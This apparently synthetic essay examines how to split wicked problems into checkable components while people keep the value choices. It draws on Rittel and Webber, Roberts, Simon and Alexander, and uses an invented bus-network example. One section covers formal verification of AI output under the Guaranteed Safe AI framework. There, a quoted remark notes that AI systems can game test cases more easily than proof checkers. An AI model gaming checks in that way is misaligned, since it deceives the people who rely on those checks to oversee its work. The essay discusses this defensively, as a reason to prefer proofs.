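# Splitting wicked tasks into verifiable subproblems and residual human judgment

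## Wicked tasks, tame components and checkable results

A wicked problem is one whose definition and solution are both in dispute. Two people can agree that a city has too much street crime but disagree about whether the cause is policing, poverty or the criminal law, and each diagnosis implies a different remedy. Planning theorists coined the term around 1970 for questions of public policy, and writers on management, design and the environment have since adopted it. A wicked task is a piece of work within such a problem, such as drawing up a school curriculum or choosing the route of a new road.

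An AI system can do much of the labour in a wicked task, but nobody can tell it in advance what a correct result would look like. One response is to split the task. Some of its parts may be tame components, where people agree on the question and on how to tell whether an answer is right. People or machines can solve and check these, leaving people to make the choices that depend on values. Whether the split succeeds depends on what makes a problem wicked and on what it takes to check an answer.

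### Wicked and tame problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, drew the contrast between wicked and tame problems in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They wanted to explain why the public was turning on planners, educators and highway engineers just as these professions were getting good at their jobs. The professions had already paved the streets and piped in the water, which nearly everyone had agreed needed doing, and the problems that remained were of a different kind.

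Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems are solving an equation, analysing an unknown compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each case the goal is clear, and so is whether the solver has reached it. Neither is clear when deciding where to build a freeway or how high to set a tax. "Wicked" here means something like malignant or tricky and doesn't imply ill intent, though they did think it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem too early. They counted nearly all public policy issues as wicked, which is a sweeping claim, since some government work, such as paying pensions on the right day, looks tame.

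Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. Five bear directly on splitting, while others, such as the uniqueness of each problem and the planner's liability for the consequences, are less relevant. The first of the five is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, whereas someone can write down beforehand everything a competent solver needs to know about a tame problem. A planner who wants to describe the problem of poverty needs figures on industry if poverty comes from a weak economy, but she needs to look into schools if it comes from poor skills and clinics if it comes from ill health. The information she needs depends on what she thinks might help, so to describe the problem completely she would first have to list every conceivable solution. Rittel and Webber concluded that finding the problem and finding the solution are the same thing.

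The work therefore has no stopping rule. A chess player knows when she has found checkmate, but a planner could always understand the problem a little better, so she stops when she runs out of time, money or patience.

There is also no true-or-false test for a plan. When a chemist proposes a structural formula, other chemists can check it against established criteria, and they will normally agree about it. Many parties are entitled to judge a plan, but none of them can set the rule for judging it. They judge it "better" or "worse" according to their interests and values.

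Chess also has a finite set of rules that covers every situation, whereas nobody has drawn up a complete list of options for dealing with street crime. People must rely on judgment alone to rule out the sillier of Rittel and Webber's own suggestions, which include disarming the police, repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes, and giving would-be thieves free loot.

Finally, trying out a solution to a wicked task has lasting consequences. A lost game of chess seldom matters to anyone but the players, but a city that builds a freeway to see how it works cannot then put everything back, because it has spent the money and the road has already changed people's lives. Similarly, pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adulthood.

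### An invented example: the bus network

In an invented example, a town asks an AI assistant to redesign its bus network. The council will pay for 1,000 service hours a week, where a service hour is one bus and its driver on the road for one hour. The residents disagree about what the buses are for. Some want frequent service along the main road, between the station, the college and the hospital, so that people will leave their cars at home. Others want a stop within a short walk of every house, because some of their neighbours on the outlying estates have no car.

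The task has no definitive formulation, because the information the assistant needs depends on what the buses are for. If they are meant to carry as many people as possible, it needs to know where residents travel. If they are meant for people without cars, it needs to know where those people live and how far they can walk. A count of current passengers will then mislead it, since the people who most need a bus may not have one to ride. The task also has no stopping rule, because another hour of computing may always turn up a slightly better network. Nor will anyone be able to call the network the council adopts true or false.

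The case is less clear for the list of options. If somebody fixes the streets, the stops and the permitted frequencies, the number of possible networks is finite, though far too large to check one by one. But the list opens again when a resident proposes taxi vouchers, an on-demand minibus, or a later start to the school day so that one vehicle can do two jobs. Restricting the options had therefore already tamed part of the problem. Trials still have consequences, but a trial timetable is easier to reverse than a trial freeway, since the council can restore the old timetable within months, even if it can't restore the evening job that someone gave up when the last bus was cut.

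So the bus task has all five properties, two of them in a milder form. It also contains questions that nobody in the town disputes, such as whether a proposed timetable fits into 1,000 hours.

### What a check requires

Research on AI safety gives the clearest account of what goes into a check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, just as aircraft and nuclear plants must already meet high safety standards. Their framework starts with two mathematical descriptions. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system affects the outside world. A verifier then supplies an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Ammann directs a programme along these lines, running until the end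 of 2027, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). She reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that ARIA had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and no longer counted on a timely international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks.

The three terms are useful well beyond the hazards Dalrymple and colleagues had in mind if they are defined a little more loosely. A specification is then any statement, fixed before the work begins, of the conditions a result must meet. The world model is the description of reality assumed in the check. The verifier is the person, procedure or program that determines whether the result meets the specification.

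In the invented town, the budget specification limits the timetable to 1,000 service hours a week. A route needs as many buses as its round-trip time divided by the interval between buses, rounded up. A 60-minute round trip with a bus every 15 minutes therefore needs four buses. If they run 13 hours a day, six days a week, the route uses 4 × 13 × 6 = 312 service hours. Three such routes use 936 hours, so the timetable passes. A spreadsheet is a sufficient verifier for this calculation. The 60-minute round trip, however, is part of the world model. If traffic stretches it to 70 minutes, each route needs five buses and the three routes use 1,170 hours, which puts the town over the limit even though the spreadsheet's arithmetic was correct.

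Every guarantee is conditional in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification over *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one per cent a step, the assured probability falls to about 60 per cent over fifty steps. A more ambitious specification also requires a world model that covers more. Checking the timetable itself requires only running times, but checking that people on the outlying estates will reach the hospital by nine requires knowing how fast they walk, how often buses run late, and whether anybody will trust a connection enough to use it.

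Dalrymple and colleagues concede that hand-built models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users or the economy, and that more accurate models of human behaviour may be harder to understand. But they argue that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This gives the town a good reason to write down its assumptions, but it doesn't ensure that they are right.

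Specifications raise a different difficulty because they require a value judgment before any checking starts. In the framework, they encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people would ideally settle by collective deliberation. (The limit of 1,000 hours is a decision about what else the town will go without.) Dalrymple and colleagues also rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would give if it worked. A pool of human judges using intuition ranks near the bottom, hand-written rules for limited properties rank higher, and a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context ranks at the top. Nobody could write that last kind for a wicked task, because residents who disagree about what the buses are for have no common list of wants to encode.

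Even when people agree on what they want, a formal specification can fail to capture it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of AI agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions from ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the original meaning. Because this is a single benchmark and the reviewers give most of their principal findings the lowest grade of certainty, the figure can't tell us how well a current system would handle a task such as a bus timetable. It does show that a formal statement can be well formed and still differ in meaning from the instruction it translates.

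### Proofs, tests and expert checks

A proof covers every case that the world model allows, not only the cases somebody tested. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its makers may infer a failure rate below one in a million miles, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this inference may fail once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple also favored proofs when an AI system does the work, because a checker that demands correctness in all cases is much harder to game than a set of test cases. Proofs take a lot of work, though, and people do not always need one. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a range of options for software, from a few light tests that catch the most likely misreadings of what a user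 meant to full specifications for formal proof, and suggests that developers choose according to how reliable the program needs to be.

Expert review is a third kind of check. According to Aarhus University's 2026 description of research mathematics, some AI systems write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a compiler verifies every step, and others write arguments in ordinary prose, which human experts have to read. An expert is slower than a compiler and may miss a gap, but she brings knowledge that nobody put into the specification or the world model. For example, an experienced scheduler who reads the town's timetable may point out that no bus can get past the school at half past three, a fact missing from the spreadsheet.

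A case from November 2026 shows how the three kinds of check can work together. Researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they had verified the code behind the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes an earlier step, in which agents built the world model by defining how the processor's instructions, registers and memory behave. To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the faulty version was insecure.

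Libnanews' *Signal* reports that people must still take about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description on trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof, with the lowest-level cryptographic routines treated as assumptions. This greatly reduces how much needs human attention, but in this project the experts could say what the encryption was supposed to do.

### Dividing a wicked task

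The proposal is to extend that division of labour to tasks where people cannot agree on the goal. An AI system would deliver the tame components, each with its check, and people would keep the value trade-offs, which are choices between options that are each better by one standard and worse by another. The residual judgment is what people must still decide once the components have passed their checks. ARIA's agenda already includes something similar. Ammann describes planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model, and lists transport routing and fleet planning as possible uses. She also treats it as an open problem how the people affected could legitimately settle the acceptable risks and competing preferences that go into a specification.

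In the invented town, the residual judgment is whether to run a few frequent bus routes or more routes with less frequent service. The 936 hours that cover three routes with a bus every 15 minutes would also cover six routes of the same length with a bus every 30 minutes. Both networks pass the budget check. The first suits residents who want people out of their cars, while the second suits those who want a stop near every house, and further arithmetic can't resolve their disagreement.

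Rittel and Webber criticised a version of this proposal in the optimisation models of their day. To run such a model, an analyst needs a set of possible solutions, constraints and a measure of performance. Setting these up, they wrote, "is the wicked part of the problem", and very likely matters more than the search for the optimum that follows. A defender of the split can accept this and still value the search, since an error in the running times hurts every resident, whatever they think the buses are for. But the defender must show that the task has tame components, and cutting it into smaller pieces does not guarantee that. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can sometimes state what safety means for a whole self-driving car when they cannot state what correctness means for the part that recognises objects. Somebody also has to define the task before anyone looks for components,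 and Nancy Roberts' strategies for coping with wicked problems differ in who holds that power.

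## Choosing who defines the problem: Roberts' coping strategies

Somebody has to tell the assistant in the bus town what the buses are for before it can check anything. If a transport officer writes the request, the officer's view of the problem becomes the specification, and the town has settled its argument about the buses by choosing who writes the instructions. In *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution*, Roberts (2000) sorted the ways of coping with a wicked problem by who gets to define it, and gave public managers a short decision tree for choosing among them.

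### The decision tree

Roberts first sorts problems by how much people disagree. A problem is simple if people agree on both the problem and the solution, as when machinists agree that a machine has broken down and how to mend it. It is complex if they disagree only about the solution, as when a community agrees that its pupils aren't learning but fights over school funding, better teachers and vouchers. It is wicked if they also disagree about what the problem is. Her example is a rural community with water shortages, wealthy newcomers buying second homes, developers who want more golf courses, and workers who drive ever further to find a job or a house they can afford. Some residents would call this a housing problem, and others a problem of jobs, transport or growth. Officials start to conserve water one year and give up the next, when the weather changes.

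Once a manager knows that the problem is wicked, she looks at who holds power. If a few stakeholders hold it, they can use an authoritative strategy, defining the problem and choosing the solution for everyone. If many stakeholders hold some power, the manager checks whether they are struggling over it. If they are, Roberts expects competitive strategies, in which each side tries to win the right to define the problem. If they aren't, the stakeholders can collaborate.

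The tree shows only which strategies are feasible. A council that holds all the power can impose its definition of the problem, but the tree doesn't establish whether it should. The tree also depends on a list of stakeholders, and adding someone to that list can change the answer about power.

### Handing the problem to a few people

Authoritative strategies are common in government. The US Congress leaves interest rates to the Federal Reserve, and when it cannot agree on which military bases to close, it gives a committee broad authority to recommend closures. In 2000 Roberts called these "taming strategies" because they reduce conflict by involving fewer people. They work only as long as everyone else accepts the result.

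A small group of specialists brings expertise and works quickly, because it argues less and doesn't have to teach everyone else its methods. But specialists can be wrong about the problem as well as the solution. In the early 1970s, executives at General Motors saw mostly American cars in parking lots and on freeways, and concluded that they had little to fear from foreign makers. Specialists also tend to look for solutions within their own experience, and citizens who leave an issue to them lose the chance to learn about it.

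Roberts illustrates these drawbacks with ASARCO's copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington. Analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built a model to estimate how many people the smelter's arsenic would kill. Drawing on a 1990 case study by Scott, Roberts reports that residents later found that the model was wrong because the analysts had made false assumptions about the terrain. The model also left out lost jobs. This made sense to an agency charged with protecting the environment, but residents had to weigh arsenic deaths against the closure of the plant.

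The false assumptions about the terrain are a fault in the world model that a better survey can correct. But even a complete survey of the hills around Tacoma could have left the analysts unaware of the missing jobs, because that omission is a limit of the specification.

Roberts' brief account omits the EPA's consultation with residents. *What Cost a Life?*, Randolph's August 1983 article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that 570 jobs and a payroll of $30 million a year were at stake. The EPA estimated that the smelter was causing about four extra lung cancer deaths a year, and that hoods over the vats of molten metal, costing $4.5 million, would reduce this to about one. Anything stricter would probably close the plant. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, took this choice to the residents in workshops and a public hearing, although the law made the decision his alone. So the EPA did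 ask the public to consider jobs, even though its model of deaths left them out.

In effect, the agency had tried to split the task between experts, who would supply the number of deaths, and residents, who would say what they were prepared to accept. But the residents didn't limit themselves to that question. The plant's manager argued that small amounts of arsenic do no harm, which would mean there was no trade-off to discuss. The state's chief epidemiologist accepted that arsenic caused cancer among smelter workers, but he had looked for extra cases in the rest of the community, found none, and called the EPA's projections "baloney". An EPA scientist replied that the agency couldn't wait for dead bodies. A member of the League of Women Voters objected to the question itself and asked why the agency didn't just clean up the mess. A contractor who lived downwind thought the company should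 be able to catch some of the arsenic and use it, which wasn't among the choices he had been given.

In *The Impact of Public Comment on Regulatory Decision-Making*, Brostrom studied the comments on the EPA's arsenic standards, which also covered other smelters and glass factories. He reports that most of the people who spoke at the Tacoma hearings supported the hoods as a reasonable compromise between jobs and health. Across all the standards, 89 per cent of the comments concerned the assessment of risk, and by his measure, which relates the number of changes to the number of comments, fewer than two per cent of these had any effect. Comments on technical matters such as emissions and equipment costs were on average twenty times as effective, and many of the resulting changes followed from new data from the affected industries. The measure understates the influence of ordinary citizens,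 since a hundred letters making the same request can produce only one change. Still, the results suggest that commenters could correct the agency's figures more easily than they could change its definition of the problem. Ruckelshaus said in 1984 that he had wanted to hear the public's views but had not promised to follow them.

The figures did need correcting. According to Brostrom, the EPA's estimate for Tacoma fell from 17.4 lung cancers a year in the proposed standard to 2.9 in the final documents. (The higher figure doesn't match the four deaths in Randolph's article, and the two can't be reconciled from these accounts.) The agency had cut its estimate of the smelter's emissions from 310 tons a year to 129. It had also raised its estimate of the harm per unit of arsenic by nearly half, and widened the area it studied from 20 to 50 kilometres around each plant after commenters said people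 further out were exposed too.

The evidence about the terrain is weaker. Brostrom reports that when the EPA replaced its modelled arsenic levels around the smelter with measured ones, the results changed little. But the EPA had revised its modelling in the meantime, so the agreement doesn't show that the first version was accurate. The EPA did know that terrain could matter. Luken, in *Setting National Standards for Inorganic Arsenic Emissions from Primary Copper Smelters*, describes extra modelling it did for this reason at two other sites. Roberts' general claim that experts can be badly wrong is better supported than her example. The smelter closed in March 1985, before the EPA had issued any rule for it. Cheap imported copper had already brought it close to closure.

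### Fighting over the problem or sharing it

In a competitive strategy, whoever wins the right to define the problem takes that right away from somebody else. Roberts sees advantages in competition, because rival firms look for new ideas and rival politicians keep power from settling in one place. She argues that when nobody can agree, it may be better for a government not to act, an assumption she finds in the US constitution. But competition becomes war at the extreme, and even a peaceful deadlock can lose business. While stakeholders at the Port of Oakland fought for years over dredging the harbour for larger container ships, the Port of Los Angeles set up a forum in which agencies and cities could cooperate, and took the business that Oakland couldn't handle.

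Competition can also change the answers in the decision tree. Admiral Rickover competed with other technical experts and outlasted them, until he had authority over American nuclear technology that few people dared to question.

Collaboration depends on the belief that the parties can achieve more together than apart. They can share costs and avoid duplicating work. But every new participant means more meetings and another set of working habits to reconcile. People from strict hierarchies may never have learned to collaborate, and if the talks fail, the parties may find it harder to agree next time.

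Roberts' main case of collaboration shows how easily experts can undo it. In 1997 the United Nations wanted a common framework for the many organisations giving aid to Afghanistan. More than 80 people from UN bodies, donor countries, charities and the Red Cross met at a workshop in Islamabad, listed 247 issues, and chose 14 to work on, making nearly all their decisions by consensus. A team of experts was then supposed to turn the results into the framework. Some of them had not attended the workshop, and others had only watched. They couldn't agree on what a framework was or what it should contain, and at last report policy makers had not approved the document.

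Roberts concludes that the experts had imposed an authoritative strategy on top of a collaborative one, although nobody had agreed to hand the problem over to them. She designed and ran the workshop herself, so she is not a neutral judge of which half of the project failed. The team also had little time to prepare, and its leader was busy winning political support elsewhere. But the aid workers in the field kept meeting over the following year and set up a joint board to oversee their programmes, which fits her explanation.

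People today would naturally use an AI system for the step that failed in Afghanistan. They could give it the notes from a public meeting and ask for a specification. It would probably return a fluent one in minutes, without the late-night redrafting that Roberts describes. But the experts' quarrels showed that there was no agreement, and a fluent document could hide that.

The workshop's consensus did not cover whether aid should depend on the Taliban changing its policy towards women. Participants disagreed about this, and they moved the discussion to lunchtimes and evenings so that it would not break up the meeting. Roberts defends the decision because people who argue only about what divides them will never start to learn from each other. But a specification based only on the main sessions would have left out one of the most serious disputes.

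### The tree in the bus town

The bus town's problem is wicked by Roberts' test because residents disagree about what the buses are for as well as about the routes. It is less clear who holds power. The council pays for the 1,000 service hours and adopts the timetable, which points to an authoritative strategy. But power is more widely spread if we also count the bus company, which has to run the service, and the voters, who can replace the council.

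Suppose the council uses its authority to decide that the buses are there to take cars off the main road. The assistant can then specify a bus every 15 minutes between the station, the college and the hospital, and look for the timetable that carries the most passengers within the budget. Only the council can reject this specification. People on the outlying estates can send comments, as the people of Tacoma did, and they may know things the council doesn't.

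Suppose instead that two groups of councillors fight an election over the buses. The winners might want a stop within 400 metres of every house, and the assistant would work to that specification. The losers couldn't reject it straight away, but they could reverse it if they won a later election. If neither side can get its way, the old timetable stays in force, and people who have never had a bus still don't get one.

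In a collaborative strategy, the estates, the college, the hospital and the bus company would work out a specification together. They might settle on a bus every 15 minutes on two main-road routes and every hour on four routes to the estates. With round trips of 60 minutes, the two frequent routes would use 624 service hours a week and the four hourly ones 312, which again makes 936. Each party can reject the specification by refusing to sign it, but only if somebody has invited it. The assistant's checks are useful here because the parties can find out during the meeting whether a proposal fits the budget. (Theorists of clumsy solutions, policies that combine several opposed definitions of a problem, go further and want the definitions themselves to remain in play.)

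### Taming as a separate strategy

The decision tree had no place for people who agree on a solution but disagree about the problem. Roberts (2018) later added this case in a workshop paper, *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy*. Her example is members of Congress who see the nation's troubles differently but all want money spent in their home districts. People may therefore be able to agree on a specification without agreeing on its purpose. In the bus town, both camps might support a fast route from the largest estate to the hospital, one to keep cars off the road and the other to help people who have no car.

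The 2018 paper also expands the three strategies to six. Competition, collaboration and authority remain, but authority now means relying on people in formal positions of leadership. Experts have a separate strategy, called rational-analytic, in which they state the problem, set a goal and criteria, compare the options and their consequences, carry out the best option and evaluate the results. They can't begin until people agree on the problem. In the design strategy, a team studies the setting, frames a problem, generates ideas, and tests a prototype with the people concerned. Roberts now prefers this strategy, and her book *Design Strategy* (2023) covers the traditional strategies in one chapter and design in most of the rest.

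The remaining strategy is taming. In 2000 this was another name for authority, but it now means loosening the requirements of the rational-analytic method, or narrowing what people apply it to, so that they can use it on a wicked problem. *Coping, taming or solving* (2017) also separates taming from coping and solving. Separating taming from authority is useful because people can tame a problem with or without formal power. Participants in the Islamabad workshop did it by consensus, and a programmer can do it alone by choosing which data to give the bus assistant.

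Roberts describes five ways of taming. The bus examples below are invented, like the town.

| Way of taming | In the bus town | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the problem into smaller pieces | Plan the main road now and the estates next year | Hours given to the main road are no longer there for the estates |
| Choose easier goals | Make the existing buses more punctual | People who live nowhere near a bus |
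| Restrict the options and control the criteria | Consider only fixed routes and score them by passengers carried | Taxi vouchers, and the value of a nearly empty evening bus to the few people on it |
| Exclude those who disagree, and limit time and resources | Consult current passengers for two weeks | Residents who would ride if they could |
| Use a less demanding method of decision | Adopt the first timetable that meets a few minimum standards | Better timetables that nobody looked for |

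For the last of these, Roberts cites Herbert Simon's model of bounded rationality, in which people settle for a good enough option, and the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen, in which solutions become attached to whatever problems are at hand.

Roberts presents the five strategies as options for making a problem manageable, but some are less acceptable than others. A town that plans one district at a time can still hear from everybody, whereas a town that excludes the people who disagree gets agreement only because they are absent. A tame component depends on agreement, so it matters a good deal who agreed. If the council consults only current passengers, they may all accept passenger numbers as the measure of a good network, and the assistant will have a specification that looks uncontroversial.

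Taming a problem makes it easier to handle, but Roberts warns that it also makes the problem harder to see as a whole, so people end up working on the problem they can solve instead of the one they have. She gives the example of officials who respond to a polluted lake by putting up notices telling people not to eat the fish, and leave the pollution alone. The notices would pass every check in a system of checked components, since an inspector could confirm that each landing stage has one and that the lettering is large enough to read, but the lake would stay as dirty as before. In the bus town, electronic displays at the main-road stops would have the same attraction. The council could specify them exactly and install them by spring, but they wouldn't bring a bus any closer to the estates.

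The officials' notices may protect somebody this summer, whereas a clean-up could take years. The harm comes when the notices replace the clean-up, and a town makes that more likely by rewarding its assistant for the number of components that pass their checks.

Roberts also separates a taming strategy from a tame problem. A problem is tame when people agree on what it is and how to solve it. People use a taming strategy on a problem they still disagree about, and they may still disagree afterwards. She adds that agreement doesn't make people right, since nearly everyone once believed that the sun went round the earth. The whole town could agree to base its timetable on a 60-minute round trip that nobody had ever timed.

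Splitting the bus task into components is a taming strategy, the first of the five in the table, and it may or may not produce any tame problems. Checking whether a timetable fits into 1,000 hours is a tame problem. How far a resident can reasonably walk to a stop is a smaller question than what the buses are for, and its answer is a number of metres. But people who want fast buses on the main road will accept a longer walk than people who are thinking of a neighbour with a bad hip, so they will still be arguing about what the buses are for.

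## Separating the components, and separating facts from values

A town that wants to divide up the task of planning its bus service has to separate the components from each other, so that somebody can schedule the drivers' shifts without redrawing the routes. It also has to separate facts from values, so that somebody can measure how far each estate is from its nearest stop without deciding how far people ought to walk. Either separation can go wrong without anybody noticing, because the pieces may look complete on their own.

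### How designers find well-structured pieces

Herbert Simon, whose model of bounded rationality Roberts cites, wrote about such pieces in the year Rittel and Webber published their ten properties. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) asked whether computers could handle problems that start without a clear structure. He listed six characteristics of a well-structured problem. The most important here is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it. The others are that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal, the steps between them and anything it might learn on the way; that it can accurately predict the real-world effects of its actions; and that all this takes a practical amount of computing.

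An architect who has to design an original house starts with almost none of this. Nobody can list in advance every structure and material she might consider (Simon's list includes camel hides and ice). She also can't fully predict the building from her drawings. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which Simon doubts was intentional.

Yet she gets the house designed. In Simon's account, the task makes her think of a floor plan and a structure. The structure makes her think of supports, a roof, walls and utilities, and the utilities of plumbing, heating and wiring. When she gets to the heating, she remembers or looks up what it must do, such as keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside, given the rate at which the walls lose heat. She has now worked out a well-structured problem for herself. Simon describes the whole design as well structured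 in the small and ill structured in the large. He thought a computer could work the same way, alternating between solving the current piece and searching a large memory for requirements that the piece brings up.

With this method, the designer is likely to neglect the connections between the pieces. She may solve one piece, move on to another, and undo the first solution because she has forgotten the reasons for it. The finished house can then pass every test she remembers to apply and still break a requirement it met months earlier. She may never think of other requirements at all. The order of work also affects the result. An architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms, and an assistant that draws the bus routes before looking for drivers will produce a different network from one that starts with the drivers, even if nobody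 intended the order to matter.

Simon mentions several protections. The designer can choose pieces that are as self-contained as possible and fix some overall limits early, as the town did with its 1,000 service hours. Large organisations also bring the specialists together. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's description, written fifty years earlier, of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant stated the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The naval constructors then drew an approximate hull, the engineers placed the engines and funnels, the ordnance staff placed the guns, and others added torpedoes, wiring, boats and wireless. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Near the end they usually found that their requirements overlapped and that not everything would fit, so they met and chose the compromises that least harmed the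 ship's value.

That last step works only if the people involved agree on what makes a ship valuable. The Sea Lords had settled this at the start, by what Roberts would call an authoritative strategy, and an architect can usually ask her client. A wicked problem differs from Simon's ill-structured problem in having several conflicting definitions rather than an incomplete one. In the bus town, the people involved would each have a different idea of what harmed the network. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reexamined Simon's claim after forty years of further research. He compared puzzles, classroom problems and design problems, and agreed that the same problem-solving principles apply to all of them, though they apply differently as the structure gets looser. This supports Simon's view of how people solve problems but has little bearing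 on how they settle disagreements about goals.

### Grouping requirements by their interactions

For his advice about self-contained pieces, Simon cited Christopher Alexander, an architect who had also studied mathematics. In *The Need for Rationality*, the introduction to *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, Alexander (1964) complained that designers rarely admit they can't solve a problem. When they can't find the order it needs, they fall back on some arbitrary form. Alexander's remedy was to derive the pieces from the requirements.

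The designer first lists every requirement that the design might fail to meet. She then decides which pairs of requirements interact, meaning that satisfying one makes it easier or harder to satisfy the other. A computer program proposes ways of dividing the list into groups and scores each division. A good division has many interactions inside the groups and few between them. The program then divides each group in the same way. The designer draws a small diagram for each of the lowest-level groups and combines the diagrams, level by level, into a complete plan. Gabriel (2023), in *Notes on "Notes on the Synthesis of Form"*, a long study of the method, connects it with cohesion and coupling, programmers' terms for how closely the parts of a module belong together and how much one module depends on another.

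Alexander's worked example was a village in India, which Gabriel notes had 600 people. The list had 141 requirements, and Alexander found interactions in about 1,400 of the 9,870 possible pairs, or roughly one in seven. The program sorted the requirements into four main groups: cattle, carts and fuel; farming and irrigation; the village's communal life; and the villagers' private lives and houses. Someone could then work on the water supply for the fields without thinking about the houses at every step.

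A small invented version for the bus town shows what the score rewards. Suppose the assistant has six requirements:

1. Buses meet the trains.
2. Students reach the college by nine.
3. A bus runs every 15 minutes on the main road.
4. Every house on the estates has a stop nearby.
5. Buses can get through the estates' narrow streets.
6. The estates have an evening service.

The first three requirements all interact with one another, because many students come by train and need a frequent bus. The last three also all interact, because residents need their nearby stop in the evening too, and parked cars make the streets narrower at night. Requirements 3 and 4 interact because they compete for service hours, which brings the total to seven interactions. Separating the first three requirements from the last three cuts only one of these, so it is clearly better than putting 1, 4 and 5 in one group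 and 2, 3 and 6 in the other, which cuts five.

But the better division cuts one interaction, the competition for hours between the main road and the estates, and that is what the town is arguing about. A count gives a minor adjustment between two parts the same weight as a conflict over the purpose of the whole task, so a division that scores well may leave that conflict where neither group has to deal with it. Somebody therefore has to read the list of cut interactions as well as the score.

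The architectural historian Philip Steadman makes a more basic objection. The method yields fairly independent groups that a designer can work on separately, but he finds it paradoxical, because to judge whether some part of a design will fail to fit its surroundings, the designer must already imagine the design that the method is meant to lead her to. This is close to Rittel and Webber's claim that finding the problem and finding the solution are the same thing. In the bus example, the narrow streets matter only if we imagine full-sized buses. With taxi vouchers, requirement 5 and its interactions disappear. The groups are reliable only for the kinds of solution that somebody had in mind when listing the requirements.

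### Alexander's case against trees

A year later, in *A City is Not a Tree*, Alexander attacked plans in which every part belongs to exactly one larger part. He called a set of city units a tree if any two units are either completely separate or one lies wholly inside the other. In a semilattice, units can overlap, as long as the part that two overlapping units share also counts as a unit. Overlap allows far more complexity, since a tree built from 20 elements can have at most 19 further subsets, while a semilattice can have more than a million.

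His simplest example is a street corner in Berkeley, where a drugstore has a newsrack at its entrance, near a traffic light. People waiting for the light read the headlines, and some of them buy a paper. The newsrack is part of the drugstore, but it also works with the light and the sidewalk. If a city gave the store to one planner and the crossing to another, either could spoil this arrangement without seeing a fault in his own work.

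Alexander also cited Ruth Glass's study of Middlesbrough, an English town of 200,000 people that she recommended dividing into 29 neighbourhoods. Glass looked at where people went to school, joined clubs, posted letters and bought groceries. The areas these places served overlapped but didn't match each other or the neighbourhoods. Similarly, many Londoners lived in one of the planners' communities and worked in another.

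These examples are good evidence that tidy divisions can miss real connections, but other parts of the essay are weaker. Alexander calls modern planned cities "entirely unsuccessful" from a human point of view, but doesn't measure their success. He argues that planners draw trees because the mind can't picture overlapping groups at once, and supports this with experiments in which people saw a pattern for about a quarter of a second and left out the overlaps when they drew it. Planners have much more time than that and can work on paper. His first illustration of a semilattice also breaks his own rule, since it includes the sets 123 and 234 but leaves out their overlap, 23. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, valued his use of graph theory but rejected some of his arguments and his conclusion that planners should adopt the semilattice as their model. Alexander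 admitted that he had no plan of such a city to show, and that overlap can also produce chaos.

His rule about shared parts is still useful for dividing a task, whatever the right model of a city is. If two components share something, such as a driver, a stop or part of the budget, that shared thing needs its own check. Otherwise the check of each component will rest on an interface assumption, which is an unchecked assumption about the other components. For example, the person checking the main-road timetable may assume that the estate buses will reach the station on time, while the person checking the estates assumes that the main-road buses will wait for them.

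### The Denver bullets

A well-known attempt to separate facts from values began with a dispute over police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to stop an armed attacker more effectively. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause much worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, but the hearings did not settle the dispute. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who studied judgment, and Leonard Adelman then helped the city choose a bullet, and described their method in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976).

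They thought the experts and the councillors had been doing each other's jobs at the hearings. When councillors asked an expert which bullet was best, his answer depended on how much a suspect's injury should count against an officer's safety, which he had not been elected to decide. Meanwhile, councillors with no training in ballistics were disputing the experts' data.

Hammond and Adelman therefore replaced the question of which bullet was best with three others: how effectively a bullet stops the person it hits, how badly it injures that person, and how much it endangers bystanders. Specialists in ballistics and gunshot wounds rated the available bullets on these three qualities, without saying which one the city should buy. Separately, elected officials and other participants judged imaginary bullets that differed in the same qualities, and the researchers used these judgments to work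 out how much weight each person gave to each quality. The participants' weights differed, and the final calculation counted the three qualities equally.

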